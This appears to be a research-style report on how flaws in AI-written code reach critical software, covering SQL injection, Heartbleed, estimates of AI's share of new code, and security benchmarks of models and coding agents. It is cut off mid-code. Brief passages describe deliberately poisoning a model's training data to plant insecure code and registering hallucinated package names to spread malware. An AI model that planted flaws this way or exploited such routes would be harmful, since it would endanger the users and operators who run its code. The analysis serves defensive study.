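# AI-written code as a route for model errors into critical software

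## From a model's suggestion to running software

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also write computer code, and programmers use them for this in two main ways. A coding assistant suggests or writes code for a programmer, who decides what to keep. GitHub Copilot, one of the best-known assistants, had passed 20 million users by mid-2025, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). A coding agent reads a project, edits files and runs tests by itself before handing over a finished change. Both produce ordinary code that runs without the model, on machines whose owners may never have used an AI product, and keeps running until somebody replaces it.

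This report examines the claim that an error in a model can reach critical systems through code the model helped write, even if no AI runs in those systems. The claim matters most for infrastructure software, on which many other systems depend, such as operating system kernels, encryption libraries, compilers, and industrial control code. Few dispute that errors can reach critical systems this way, since human errors always have. It is much harder to establish whether model errors do so often enough to matter, and more often than the human errors they replace.

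### A flaw in one line of code

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make the program do something it should not. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) reproduces the formal definition, which requires damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone reads, alters or blocks access to something without the right to do so.

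Suppose a program lets signed-in users search their own items by name. The items sit in a database, which takes its instructions in a language called SQL. The programmer can build the instruction by pasting the user's text into it:

```java
String sql = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + user
           + "' AND itemname = '" + search + "'";
```

A search for "lamp" works as intended. But a user can also type `name' OR 'a'='a`. The quotation mark after "name" ends the search text early, and the database reads the remainder as part of the instruction. Since "a" always equals "a", the condition now holds for every row, and the user gets everybody's items. The case comes from MITRE's *CWE-89*, which also gives a string that deletes the items instead of listing them. The safe version keeps instruction and data apart:

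```java
PreparedStatement q = connection.prepareStatement(
    "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND itemname = ?");
q.setString(1, user);
q.setString(2, search);
```

The question marks are placeholders, and the database treats whatever fills them as data, never as instructions. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) recommends the same pattern. Both versions return the same results for an ordinary search, so both will pass a test that only checks whether the search works.

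The flaw in the first version is SQL injection, number 89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness classes, or types of flaw, that the non-profit MITRE maintains. A CVE is the public identifier of one specific vulnerability in one product. If a thousand shops each wrote the bad line themselves, their flaws would share a weakness class but could in principle have a thousand CVEs. A security advisory is a public notice that describes a vulnerability and usually its fix. Not every advisory has a CVE. The database behind GitHub's *Global security advisories* holds both CVEs and notices that originated on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, so counts of advisories and CVEs do not match.

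Two common ways to look for such flaws automatically are static analysis and exploit tests. Static analysis examines the code without running it. It often finds SQL injection, as MITRE notes, but it raises false alarms when a program makes the input safe in a way the tool does not recognise, and it can miss a query that passes through an external library. An exploit test attacks the running program and counts a vulnerability only if the attack works. Here it would enter the malicious string and check whether other people's items came back. A successful attack is solid evidence of a flaw, but a failed one may only mean that nobody thought of the right attack.

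### The path and its checks

An unsafe line of code written by a model is easiest to stop while it is still a suggestion, because nobody has built anything on it yet. The programmer can ask for a secure version, but Mousavi and colleagues found that targeted security instructions removed some errors from Copilot's code and did not reliably remove all of them.

Next, somebody has to accept the code. With an assistant, this is the programmer, and programmers are inconsistent at catching flaws. Mousavi and colleagues had 44 professional developers do one security task in Java with Copilot and a different one without it. Copilot helped them produce working code but did not significantly improve its security. The participants knew that the researchers would judge security, yet only two mentioned it in their prompts, and many did not notice that their finished code was insecure. Copilot ran on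 GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the results are better evidence of how people pay attention than of what current models write. With an agent, code may be accepted once it passes the tests that the agent runs, and insecure code can pass a test that searches for a lamp.

The change then reaches the project as one or more commits (recorded changes to the code, each with an author and date). Another programmer reviews it, and the project runs its tests and any static analysis it uses. A reviewer who knows SQL injection will probably spot the pasted query. A missing check is harder to see, because every line that is there may be correct. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that flaws introduced by AI last longer where review is shallow. This finding is plausible but only suggestive, because the detector used to tell AI code from human code was right only about 72% of the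 time in the paper's own evaluation, on a test set split evenly between the two.

Merging makes the change part of the project's main code. Maintainers, the people responsible for a project, can refuse to merge until the checks pass and one of them has approved. Once merged, the flaw is one line among many thousands, and no one has a particular reason to look at it. The maintainers then release the code as a numbered version. A trial version or a security audit can still catch the flaw at this stage, but people who try out a new version mostly notice what breaks, so they are likely to miss an unsafe query that still works.

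Other programs then include the released software as a dependency, meaning software written by others that they rely on. Their developers seldom read all of it, so they depend mostly on warnings, which can come only after someone finds a flaw. Once an advisory about the flaw is published, GitHub can alert every project on its site that uses the affected package and has turned alerts on, but only if GitHub has reviewed the advisory.

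In the last stage, operation, the organisation running the program can limit the damage. MITRE suggests giving the program a database account with as few rights as possible and, as an emergency measure, using a firewall that blocks known attack patterns. Only a fixed version of the program removes the flaw, and each operator has to install that version.

### Heartbleed

A person wrote Heartbleed, the best-known flaw to travel this whole path. It was in OpenSSL, an encryption library that a great many web servers use for HTTPS, or encrypted web traffic. OpenSSL's Heartbeat feature lets a computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message, along with the message's length, for the other computer to send back. *The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, explains that OpenSSL returned as many bytes as the sender had declared, without checking that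 number against the message's real length. An attacker could send almost nothing, declare the maximum length, and receive up to about 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to the message in the server's memory, possibly including passwords and private encryption keys. Adding a single comparison of the two lengths fixed the flaw.

OpenSSL added the code containing the Heartbleed bug on 31 December 2011 and released it on 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw in March 2014, and the project published a short advisory on 7 April. In it, OpenSSL (2014) described a missing bounds check, listed the affected versions, thanked Mehta and told users to upgrade to version 1.0.1g. *CVE-2014-0160* (2014), the vulnerability's entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists its weakness class as CWE-125, reading outside the intended stretch of memory. Robin Seggelmann, who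 wrote the code, said that he had forgotten to validate a variable containing a length and that his reviewer had missed it too, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *German engineer who created ‘Heartbleed’ bug says it was an accident* (2014).

Durumeric and colleagues estimate that 24–55% of the HTTPS servers among the million most popular websites were initially vulnerable to Heartbleed, along with at least 44 of the top 100 sites. The range is wide because many sites had installed the fix before anyone scanned them. When the researchers took their first measurement, within two days of the announcement, 11% of the servers were still vulnerable, and they had to estimate the earlier figure from the server software and features they could see. Netcraft, a company that surveys web servers, found the Heartbeat feature enabled on 17.5% of the encrypted sites in its own survey, which covered a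 different population. The bug reached so many systems because web servers, mail servers, databases and VPN software all included OpenSSL. Durumeric and colleagues also identified more than 70 models of vulnerable embedded devices and software packages.

All of the top 100 sites had the fix within 48 hours, but 3% of HTTPS sites in the top million were still vulnerable almost two months later. Operators who could not upgrade had to recompile the library to turn Heartbeat off, because there was no setting for it. Attempts to exploit the flaw began within a day of the announcement, and traffic records from four sites showed no earlier attempts.

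Heartbleed shows how an error in written code can reach running software and stay there, though it isn't evidence about AI. One author and one reviewer missed a small omission, which then remained in the software for two years.

### How a model comes to write a flaw

When a model writes the code, the later steps stay the same but the mistake has a different origin. One source is the model's training data, which includes huge amounts of public code, a good deal of it insecure. Wang et al. and Mousavi et al. both warn that models may reproduce these insecure patterns. A model could learn to write the pasted query this way, and code like that compiles, runs and looks familiar. One model could also leave the same flaw in many unrelated programs, which would then be open to the same attack. Human programmers have also repeated flaws across programs, and MITRE records that in 2008 a single injection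 string worked against many different ones.

A model can also invent facts, such as the name of a package (ready-made software that programmers install from a public registry). In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked every package they mentioned against the live Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, 3.6–5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist. A 2024 study using the same prompts found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones, so most of the improvement has been among the worst models.

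An invented package name normally does little harm, because the installation fails and the programmer notices. But an attacker can ask models for code, collect the names they make up and register malicious packages under them. When a later user receives the same suggestion and installs the package, the attacker's code runs on that user's machine. The five models Churilov tested had 104 invented names in common, which an attacker could register. He found that only about 1% of the invented names had been registered within six months, by anyone for any purpose. At least 23 of the names that the models suggested had hosted malware in the past, and one acquired malware after his tests. These findings come from a single researcher, who lowered his earlier rates by about a fifth after a stricter check, partly because he had counted correct code as invented.

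Someone can also deliberately give a model a tendency to write insecure code, for instance by slipping doctored examples into its training data. A planted flaw, unlike an accidental one, has a designer, who can choose a form that reviewers are likely to overlook and who knows afterwards what to look for in other people's software.

### How many flaws get through

Whatever the origin, the number of flaws that end up in a program follows from simple arithmetic:

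surviving flaws = number of changes × share flawed × share missed by checks

Suppose a project takes in 100 changes, 5% of them have a flaw, and the checks miss 20% of the flaws. One flaw gets through (100 × 0.05 × 0.20). The programmers then start using AI and deliver 200 changes. Still only 5% are flawed, but reviewers have twice as much to read, and the checks now miss 30% of the flaws. Three flaws get through (200 × 0.05 × 0.30), even though the AI's code is no worse than the programmers' was.

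AI can change each factor separately, and in either direction. It can raise the number of changes because writing code takes less time. The flawed share can rise or fall, depending on the model and on the programmer who would otherwise have written the code. The missed share rises when reviewers are tired, and AI tools that help with review may lower it. If the flawed share in the example had halved to 2.5% and the reviewers had kept up, the doubled output would still have left 1 flaw. A study that measures only one factor therefore cannot show how the total number of missed flaws changes.

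Most projects have more than one check, so the missed share depends on how much the checks' misses overlap. Two checks that each miss 40% of flaws let 16% through if their misses are independent, but 40% if they miss the same flaws. This could matter when the same model writes and reviews the code, because it may have the same blind spots in both roles. The formula also counts every flaw equally, whether it is a nuisance or as serious as Heartbleed, and it covers only new flaws entering the software, not old ones that someone later finds and repairs.

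Most importantly, each factor should be compared with its human counterpart, and that comparison is easy to get wrong. Mousavi and colleagues cite a test by Asare and colleagues, who built prompts for Copilot from places where human programmers had once introduced vulnerabilities. Copilot repeated the same vulnerability in about 33% of cases. Because the researchers chose only cases where humans had erred, the result does not show whether Copilot or human programmers write safer code. Finding that out would require giving people and models the same new tasks and checking the results in the same way.

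## How much new code AI writes

Published estimates of the share of new code that AI writes range from about 5% to more than 80%. Part of that gap is real, because programmers at companies that build AI models use them more than the average programmer does. Much of the rest arises because the estimates count different things.

The share of code attributed to AI depends on how it is measured. Suppose a programmer accepts a 30-line function from a coding assistant, rewrites 10 of those lines, adds 10 more and commits the result. Using its logs, her employer could credit AI with the 30 lines she accepted (75% of the 40-line commit) or the 20 that survived (50%). Someone searching the project's history for the traces that some AI tools leave in commits might find none and count 0%. A statistical detector would label the whole function AI-written or human based on its style. A researcher relying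 on programmers' disclosures would learn about the AI only if she mentioned it.

### What companies report

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, as McKenna (2024) reported in Fortune. Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next ‘26*, put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall. He described this code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers" but did not explain how Google calculates the share.

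Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses a different definition, the share of the company's merged code that its model Claude wrote, and reports that this was more than 80% as of May 2026. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in January that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%, so the May figure does not show an increase. Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of about 30% in April 2025. Nobody outside these companies has checked any of the figures, and all three companies sell AI coding tools, so they have a reason to count generously.

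The share of code written by AI also doesn't show how much code there is. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. If Claude wrote 80% of that, its code alone was 6.4 times what the engineer merged in 2024, and the remaining 20% was 1.6 times the 2024 total. This estimate is rough because it applies a company-wide share to a typical engineer, but it suggests that most of Claude's code added to what people used to write rather than replacing it. Anthropic concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but even code of little value needs a reviewer to check its security.

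Google's newest figures come from Alphabet's third-quarter earnings call in 2026. Pichai said teams in Chrome, Ads and Search had used the company's new Gemini 4 Argon model to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, which relays a report by the outlet Digit. If he meant 30% fewer errors per line, total errors fell by only about 5% (1.35 × 0.70 = 0.945). If he meant 30% fewer errors in total, errors per line fell by almost half. Either would be good news, but the report does not explain what counts as an error, or whether the figure could reflect security flaws that nobody has found yet.

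### Signatures in public commits

Outsiders can count the commits in public GitHub projects. The most repeated figure is that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes 4% of them. It appears to come from O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos (2026), in *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 5 February. They also forecast that the share would pass 20% of daily commits by the end of 2026. According to Amplifying, an index of AI products, Anthropic cites SemiAnalysis for the 4%, so Anthropic's use of the number does not independently confirm it.

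A later count comes from AI Focus' *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026):

| Week beginning | Public commits | Claude Code commits | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | 27.7 million | 180,000 | about 0.7% |
| 16 March 2026 | 57.8 million | 2.6 million | 4.5% |

All AI coding tools together made up about 5% in March. Claude Code's share grew very fast over the six months, but it was only slightly above the SemiAnalysis estimate from six weeks earlier. The two counts may have used different methods, so this is weak evidence of a slowdown. Still, the share would have to more than quadruple between March and December for the forecast to come true.

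Total weekly commits rose by about 30 million, and commits signed by Claude Code account for only about 8% of that rise. AI Focus thinks AI tools probably drove part of the rest. This is plausible, but automated accounts or ordinary growth in GitHub's use would produce the same numbers.

Signature counts miss a lot of AI code. Hanqing Zhao of Georgia Tech, whose team looks for AI signatures in the history of vulnerable code, told Infosecurity Magazine that Claude Code always leaves a signature, while the suggestions Copilot offers as a programmer types leave no trace. People also delete signatures. Zhao said that the OpenClaw project relies heavily on AI but that its developers have removed most of the traces. Claude Code's 4.5 of the 5 percentage points may therefore reflect how reliably it leaves a signature as much as how many people use it.

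Counting signed commits can also overstate how much code agents write. A signature marks a whole commit, whether the agent wrote a thousand lines or corrected a typo in a file that a person wrote. If people who work with agents commit in smaller steps, the agents' share of commits will exceed their share of code. Missing signatures are probably the larger problem, since they affect entire products, but nobody has measured the net effect.

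### Detecting AI code by its style

A detector works from the code itself, so it doesn't need signatures. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, Science, 2026) is the largest study to use one, and it covers Python code.

To train a detector, the researchers needed functions (self-contained blocks of code that do one job) that they knew were written by a human or by AI. Most of the human examples came from 2018, before capable code models existed. For the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. Because both functions in a pair did the same job, the detector had to learn differences in style rather than subject. The researchers then ran the detector on 5 million functions from 31 million commits, made between 2019 and 2024 by about 100,000 developers in the United States and 60,000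 in five other countries.

By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions from developers in the US, 23–24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. The US share was 5% in 2022, according to ITPro's *AI coding is taking off in the US*. An earlier version of the study behind these figures, a 2025 preprint by Daniotti and colleagues, estimated 15.4% for Russia and 11.7% for China. Its estimates for the other countries differ slightly, with 30.1% for the US. The Chinese estimate is the least certain because many programmers there use Gitee, a rival to GitHub. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced developers for 27%.

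The detector's area under the ROC curve was 0.96, meaning that it would give a random AI function from the test set a higher "AI" score than a random human one about 96% of the time. This is not the share of functions it classifies correctly, so it is not directly comparable with the 72% accuracy of the detector that Wang and colleagues used. The paper also gives an average true-positive rate of 0.95.

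Even a good detector produces a biased total if nobody corrects for its mistakes, since it flags some human code and misses some AI code. Daniotti and colleagues use this correction:

AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of human-written functions that the detector wrongly flags as AI-written, and the true-positive rate is the share of AI-written functions that it correctly flags. With a true-positive rate of 95% and an illustrative false-positive rate of 10%, a detector that flags 35% of all functions gives an estimated AI-written share of (0.35 − 0.10) ÷ (0.95 − 0.10), or about 29%. But if the detector actually flags 15% of present-day human code, the true share is only 25%. The estimate's accuracy depends on whether the error rates from the test set hold for real projects.

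There is some reason to trust these estimates. The preprint's estimate for the United States is 0% in 2020, before the AI tools arrived, and jumps after the releases of Copilot and ChatGPT. A method that mostly picked up noise would not show this pattern. The estimates for recent code could still be wrong if human style has changed since 2018, for instance because programmers have picked up habits from AI. In the published paper, the method was also somewhat less accurate on code from newer models and from real chatbot conversations, though retraining on the newer models' code helped.

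Daniotti and colleagues are also more confident in their 29% estimate because it is close to what Microsoft and Amazon have said about their own code. That agreement is weak evidence as long as the companies' definitions are unknown. Anthropic, by contrast, puts Claude's share of its merged code in the low single digits before February 2025, when the detector was already attributing 29% of American Python functions to AI. It seems unlikely that a leading AI company used AI far less than ordinary GitHub users did, so the two figures probably measure different things. Anthropic may have left out code that its engineers copied from a chatbot or accepted as a suggestion.

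The study's data also end before coding agents became widespread, so its 29% is best read as a careful estimate for the earlier period of AI coding assistants. The share in 2026 is very likely higher.

### What developers declare

Some programmers write down that they used AI. In *Developers and Generative AI*, Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub in January 2025 for commits, issues (bug reports and requests) and pull requests (proposals to merge a change) that mentioned ChatGPT or Copilot. They found 1,179,653. Most had nothing to do with AI-written code, and many came from projects that were building a chatbot into their own product. The researchers kept only those with phrases that suggested AI use, such as "ChatGPT to generate", and dropped duplicates and projects with fewer than ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), which left 35,572.

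Even these did not reliably show who wrote the code. In 21,933 of them, Copilot had written the description of a pull request, but not necessarily any of the change itself. The researchers read a sample by hand and confirmed that a developer had used the tool for a software task in 343 of 728 cases for ChatGPT and 281 of 933 for Copilot. Of the confirmed ChatGPT cases, 84 involved writing or improving a feature, while others involved tests, documentation or learning how something works.

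The study was not meant to produce a percentage, and its researchers warn that people may disclose AI help mainly where they expect others to accept it. It is useful here as a check on the other methods. A simple keyword search would have overstated confirmed use many times over, and "used AI" includes many uses that don't put a model's code into a program.

### From lines of code to exposure

Even a perfect count of AI-written lines would be a poor measure of how exposed the world is to model errors, because the risk also depends on what the code does. Two projects might each add 1,000 lines, 750 of them written by AI. In one, the AI-written lines are tests, which aren't normally shipped to users, and an error does its damage indirectly, by letting a flaw elsewhere go unnoticed. In the other, they decode messages that strangers send over the internet, as OpenSSL's Heartbeat code did, and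 an error could give an attacker other people's data.

The measures above also don't account for how widely code is used. They would give a line in a script that one person runs once the same weight as a line in OpenSSL, though an omission like the one behind Heartbleed would hardly matter in the script. In their preprint, Daniotti and colleagues also describe leaving out any function in which a commit changed 80% of the lines or fewer. That is sensible for judging style, but it excludes small edits to existing functions, which can easily remove or break a security check.

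A better measure would track code through to release, since that is normally when other people start to run it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same project, it would have about 2.2 times as much activity per release (2.8 ÷ 1.3). Some of that extra work may never reach users, in which case counts of commits or lines overstate users' exposure to AI-written code. Alternatively, each release may contain more changes, which would give reviewers more to check. These explanations have opposite implications for security, and the totals alone are not enough to tell them apart.

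Estimates of the extra coding activity associated with AI use vary widely. Daniotti and colleagues associate the US level of AI use at the end of 2024 with 3.6% more commits. The whole increase came from experienced developers, who made 6.2% more commits. The researchers think errors in measuring AI use make their estimate too low. A project where AI writes 30% of the code therefore doesn't necessarily have 30% more code to review.

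These figures establish very little about infrastructure software. Google's 75% covers all its new code, with no separate figure for Bigtable, a database service that many Google products depend on, or for the company's new Mac app. The count of public commits counts a student's exercise the same as a change to an encryption library. Python accounts for only about 17% of code on GitHub, by the estimate that Daniotti and colleagues use, and operating system kernels and encryption libraries are mostly written in other languages, chiefly C. Their maintainers may also be much less willing to accept AI-written code than maintainers of the average project, or may receive a lot of it without knowing. Projects that ask contributors to disclose AI help, as the Linux kernel does, could eventually provide better numbers, but only to the extent that contributors comply.

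## Security tests of code written by models and agents

How AI-written code affects security depends on how flawed it is and whether it is safer than what a person would have written. Researchers estimate how often it is flawed by giving models programming tasks and searching the results for vulnerabilities. Their estimates differ widely, largely because they set different tasks and use different methods to decide whether a program is vulnerable.

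### Early tests of Copilot

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested GitHub Copilot within about two months of its trial release in June 2021. For *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, they wrote 89 short, incomplete programs and asked Copilot for up to 25 ways to finish each one. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The researchers had designed each task so that a simple, working answer could easily contain one particular weakness, usually one from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. The rate for ordinary programming could therefore be much lower.

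In one scenario, Copilot had to write C code that turned three random decimal numbers into text. Its top suggestion reserved 32 characters of memory for each number. Numbers of that type can take up to 47 characters, plus one to mark the end, so a large enough number would make the program overwrite the memory after the reserved space. Most numbers fit, so the program would usually work.

Results varied widely between scenarios. In three C scenarios, a program had to request memory and confirm that it had received some before using it. Copilot left out the confirmation or made a similar mistake in 58 of 66 programs. In a Python scenario about checking web addresses, none of its 18 programs had the weakness being tested for. An average over all scenarios therefore depends heavily on which ones the researchers include.

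Pearce and colleagues checked most programs with CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, and inspected the others by hand. They counted a program as safe if Copilot assembled an unsafe database query but stopped before using it, and they looked only for the weakness that each scenario was about. Both choices make the 40% too low as an estimate of how many programs had any flaw. They did not check whether the programs performed the assigned task, so a program that changed a database record instead of deleting it could still count as secure.

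In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) tested Copilot at 152 places in C and C++ projects where people had introduced known vulnerabilities. They cut each file off just before the flawed lines and let Copilot continue. Copilot repeated the vulnerability in about 33% of cases and wrote the eventual fix in about 25%. The remaining 42% or so matched neither version and could have been safe or flawed in some other way.

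Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers. But the humans had written vulnerable code in all 152 cases, so any tool that sometimes wrote something different would have looked better. Copilot may also have seen the vulnerable or fixed versions of some of these files in training.

### Large surveys with static analysis

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) continues a series that has tested over 150 models. The company sets 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four weakness classes. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment describing what the function should do. The function can be written securely or insecurely, and the comment doesn't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code.

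On average, 55% of the functions passed the security scan and 45% had a flaw, about the same as two years earlier. Over roughly the same period, the share of the models' code with valid syntax rose from about 50% to more than 95%.

The average hides a sharp split between weakness classes:

| Weakness class | What goes wrong | Functions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure encryption (CWE-327) | The program uses an outdated or broken method | 86% |
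| SQL injection (CWE-89) | User input becomes part of a database instruction | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-80) | A web page runs code that an attacker entered as text | 15% |
| Log injection (CWE-117) | An attacker forges entries in a program's activity log | 13% |

The pass rate would have been 84% if Veracode had tested only the first two classes, and 14% if it had tested only the last two. The headline figure of 55% therefore depends as much on Veracode's choice of weaknesses as on the models. It also doesn't quite match the breakdowns. The four class rates average 49%, although every class has the same number of tasks, and the four language rates average 51.5%. Veracode may have calculated these figures from different sets of models.

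The two classes with low rates are also hard to judge from a single function. A function that writes a user's name into a web page is dangerous only if no other part of the program removes harmful characters from the name. Pearce and colleagues counted one such program as safe because the page template might do this. A scanner with stricter rules would flag it, and some of the failures in these two classes could be false alarms of this kind.

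Models that reason step by step before answering did better. OpenAI's GPT-5 series, with extended reasoning, passed 70–72% of the time, and Veracode suggests that the reasoning works like an internal code review. The other new models it tested, including Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6, scored about as well as their predecessors. Veracode plausibly attributes this lack of progress to how models are trained. Developers train them partly on whether their code passes tests, but the secure and insecure versions of a function usually pass the same tests, as the two versions of the item search did, so this training doesn't favor the secure version.

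Veracode sells scanning software, uses its own product to decide what counts as a flaw, and recommends mandatory scanning based on these results. The 45% figure may still be right, but these are good reasons to look for tests that use another method. The models Veracode tested are also several generations old.

*The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026) covers more kinds of programs. Flood, working for the security consultancy IOActive, gave 730 prompts, covering 27 programming languages, to each of 27 models and coding applications. He used 72 small static analysis programs to classify the 19,710 resulting code samples as adequately protected, partially protected or exploitable. They classified 31.6% of the samples as exploitable and 52.6% as adequately protected.

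The models scored higher inside coding applications than on their own. GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% when Flood used the model directly, 78.7% inside OpenAI's Codex app, and 83.8% when the app had extra security instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.9% on its own and 63.4% inside Claude Code. Testing only the model could therefore make the tool that programmers use look worse than it is.

Some of the rankings are odd, though. StarCoder2, a small open model, scored 62.8%, ahead of both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 used directly. This may mean that greater general ability has not improved security, but the score also doesn't depend on whether the code works, and a short program that does little has fewer places for a detector to find a flaw. The report is also inconsistent. It gives three different averages between 58.1% and 59.8%, and it describes memory safety as 100% secure although its table lists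 61.1% of the buffer overflow samples as vulnerable. Differences of a few points between models are therefore weak evidence that one writes more secure code than another.

Flood ran the same prompts five times on 20 models, with a setting that makes their output more varied. Each model's overall score changed by only 6.65 points on average, but 13.8% of the tests got full marks on some runs and zero on others. So two programmers who ask the same model for the same thing could get a safe program and an unsafe one.

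### Exploit tests and the secure-pass rate

Static analysis can both flag safe code and miss real flaws, and its errors depend on the programming language and the tool's rules. Exploit tests mostly err by missing flaws, so the share of programs that pass them is an upper limit on the share that are secure.

Exploit tests also need a working program to attack, which makes it natural to test function and security together. The usual measure is the secure-pass rate:

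secure-pass rate = attempts that work and withstand every exploit ÷ all attempts

If 80 of 100 programs work and exploits succeed against 20 of those, the secure-pass rate is 60%. A program that doesn't work counts as a failure even if it is secure, so a model cannot improve its score by writing code that does very little. But a low rate can result from broken programs as well as insecure ones, and the share of working programs is needed to tell which.

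BaxBench, which Vero and colleagues published in 2025, is the best-known test of this type. A model has to write 28 web services (programs that run on a server and answer requests over the internet), each in 14 programming frameworks. Security experts wrote the tests and exploits by hand. For example, to check whether an attacker can read files that should be off limits, the test places a random string in such a file and tries to obtain it through the service, and the attack has worked if the service returns the string.

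Writing exploits by hand is slow, and published tasks tend to end up in the training data of later models. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses GPT-5 to create new tasks, along with their tests and exploits. It keeps only exploits that succeed against a vulnerable version of a program and fail against a repaired one. The researchers inspected 71 of these exploits and found one that was unsound. They left out attacks that overload a service, because these often raised false alarms by penalising programs for limits that the task had never specified.

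The 40 new services make up AutoBaxBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, did best on both sets:

| Test set | Programs that work | Secure-pass rate | Working programs with a successful exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | 81% | 60% | 26% |
| AutoBaxBench, easy | 81% | 36% | 56% |
| AutoBaxBench, medium | 84% | 40% | 52% |
| AutoBaxBench, hard | 83% | 25% | 70% |

The model wrote working programs about equally often in all four sets, so the lower secure-pass rates on AutoBaxBench are almost entirely due to successful attacks.

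The new services may not be harder to secure. When von Arx and colleagues ran their automatically written exploits on the original BaxBench services, they found more than twice as many insecure programs as the experts' exploits had, partly because the new exploits tried more kinds of attack. Doubling the 26% in the first row would lower the secure-pass rate to about 39%, close to the 40% for the medium set, which the researchers designed to be similarly complex. This estimate is rough, because the doubling was measured across all the models and may not hold for the best one. But it suggests that much of the gap between the two benchmarks comes from better attacks, and that the 60% was too high.

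There are few newer results for BaxBench. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) includes a run of all 28 services in a single framework, without a reminder about security. Of the 28 programs, 26 worked and 17 of those also withstood the exploits, a secure-pass rate of 61% (17 of 28). With so few programs, the uncertainty range is about 42–76%, too wide to show whether models have improved since 2025.

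The same paper shows why the denominator matters. In another run, a coding agent that received security requirements while it worked produced 19 working programs, 16 of them secure. That is 84% of working programs, compared with 65% in the first run. But the secure-pass rate was slightly lower, at 57%, because fewer programs worked. A claim such as "84% secure" can therefore mean less than it appears to when it leaves out the programs that didn't work. The runs used different frameworks and set-ups, so comparing them doesn't show whether the requirements helped.

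### How existing code affects new code

In most of these tests, the model starts with an empty file or a short fragment. Programmers more often add to existing projects, and a coding agent reads parts of the project before it writes anything. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether flaws in existing code carry over into new code. They gave agents identical tasks and changed only whether similar code nearby was secure, so any difference in the security of the new code, beyond chance, must come from the surrounding code.

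Their first experiment used 24 services from AutoBaxBench, each in four frameworks, for 96 tasks in total. An agent had to add a new service to a project that already contained zero to five finished services. The new service didn't depend on these neighbours, and the instructions didn't mention them or security. The researchers made a secure and an insecure version of every neighbour by adding or removing small patches, and confirmed that both versions worked.

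One study tested GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each inside a coding agent, with three attempts per task. Compared with having no neighbours, insecure neighbours lowered the secure-pass rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points, and secure neighbours raised it by 4.4. The average gap between the secure and insecure conditions was therefore 7.8 points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, at 12.5 points.

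A drop of 3.4 points is about 10 of the 288 attempts that each agent made in a condition, so chance could account for much of any one agent's result. The stronger evidence is that all three agents' results moved in the same direction, and that five neighbours had a larger effect than one when the researchers told the agents to follow the existing style. Neighbours whose weaknesses could not occur in the new service made little consistent difference, which suggests that the agents were picking up specific patterns and not simply writing worse code in a bad project.

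### Filling gaps in C and C++ projects

The second experiment used real projects and found much larger effects. Sun and colleagues started with CyberGym, a collection of 1,507 documented memory errors in C and C++ software. They kept the 253 errors whose fix affected a single function and whose project contained similar code elsewhere. They reviewed about 50 of these by hand and selected 20, from FFmpeg (video), Ghostscript (printing and PDF files), libxml2 (structured text), OpenSC (smart cards) and c-blosc2 (data compression).

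For each error, the researchers removed the part of the function where it had occurred and described in words what the missing code should do, without mentioning the danger. They prepared two versions of the project, one in which similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety check and one in which it did not. The agent then wrote the missing code. An attempt counted as a success if the project could be built (turned into a runnable program) and did not crash on an input known to trigger the original error.

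This time they tested five agents, adding ones based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. All five did worse when the similar code was insecure, by 25 to 49 percentage points, with an average of 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell the most, from 91% with secure code nearby to 42% with insecure code. Each success rate comes from 100 attempts, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

One of the tasks comes from OpenSC, which lets programs communicate with smart cards such as electronic identity cards. A smart card stores files in directories, and each file has a path. The missing code had to copy the path of the parent directory, append two bytes to identify a new file, and try the next number if a file with that path already existed. Simplified, a safe version of the first part looks like this:

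```c
path = parent_path;
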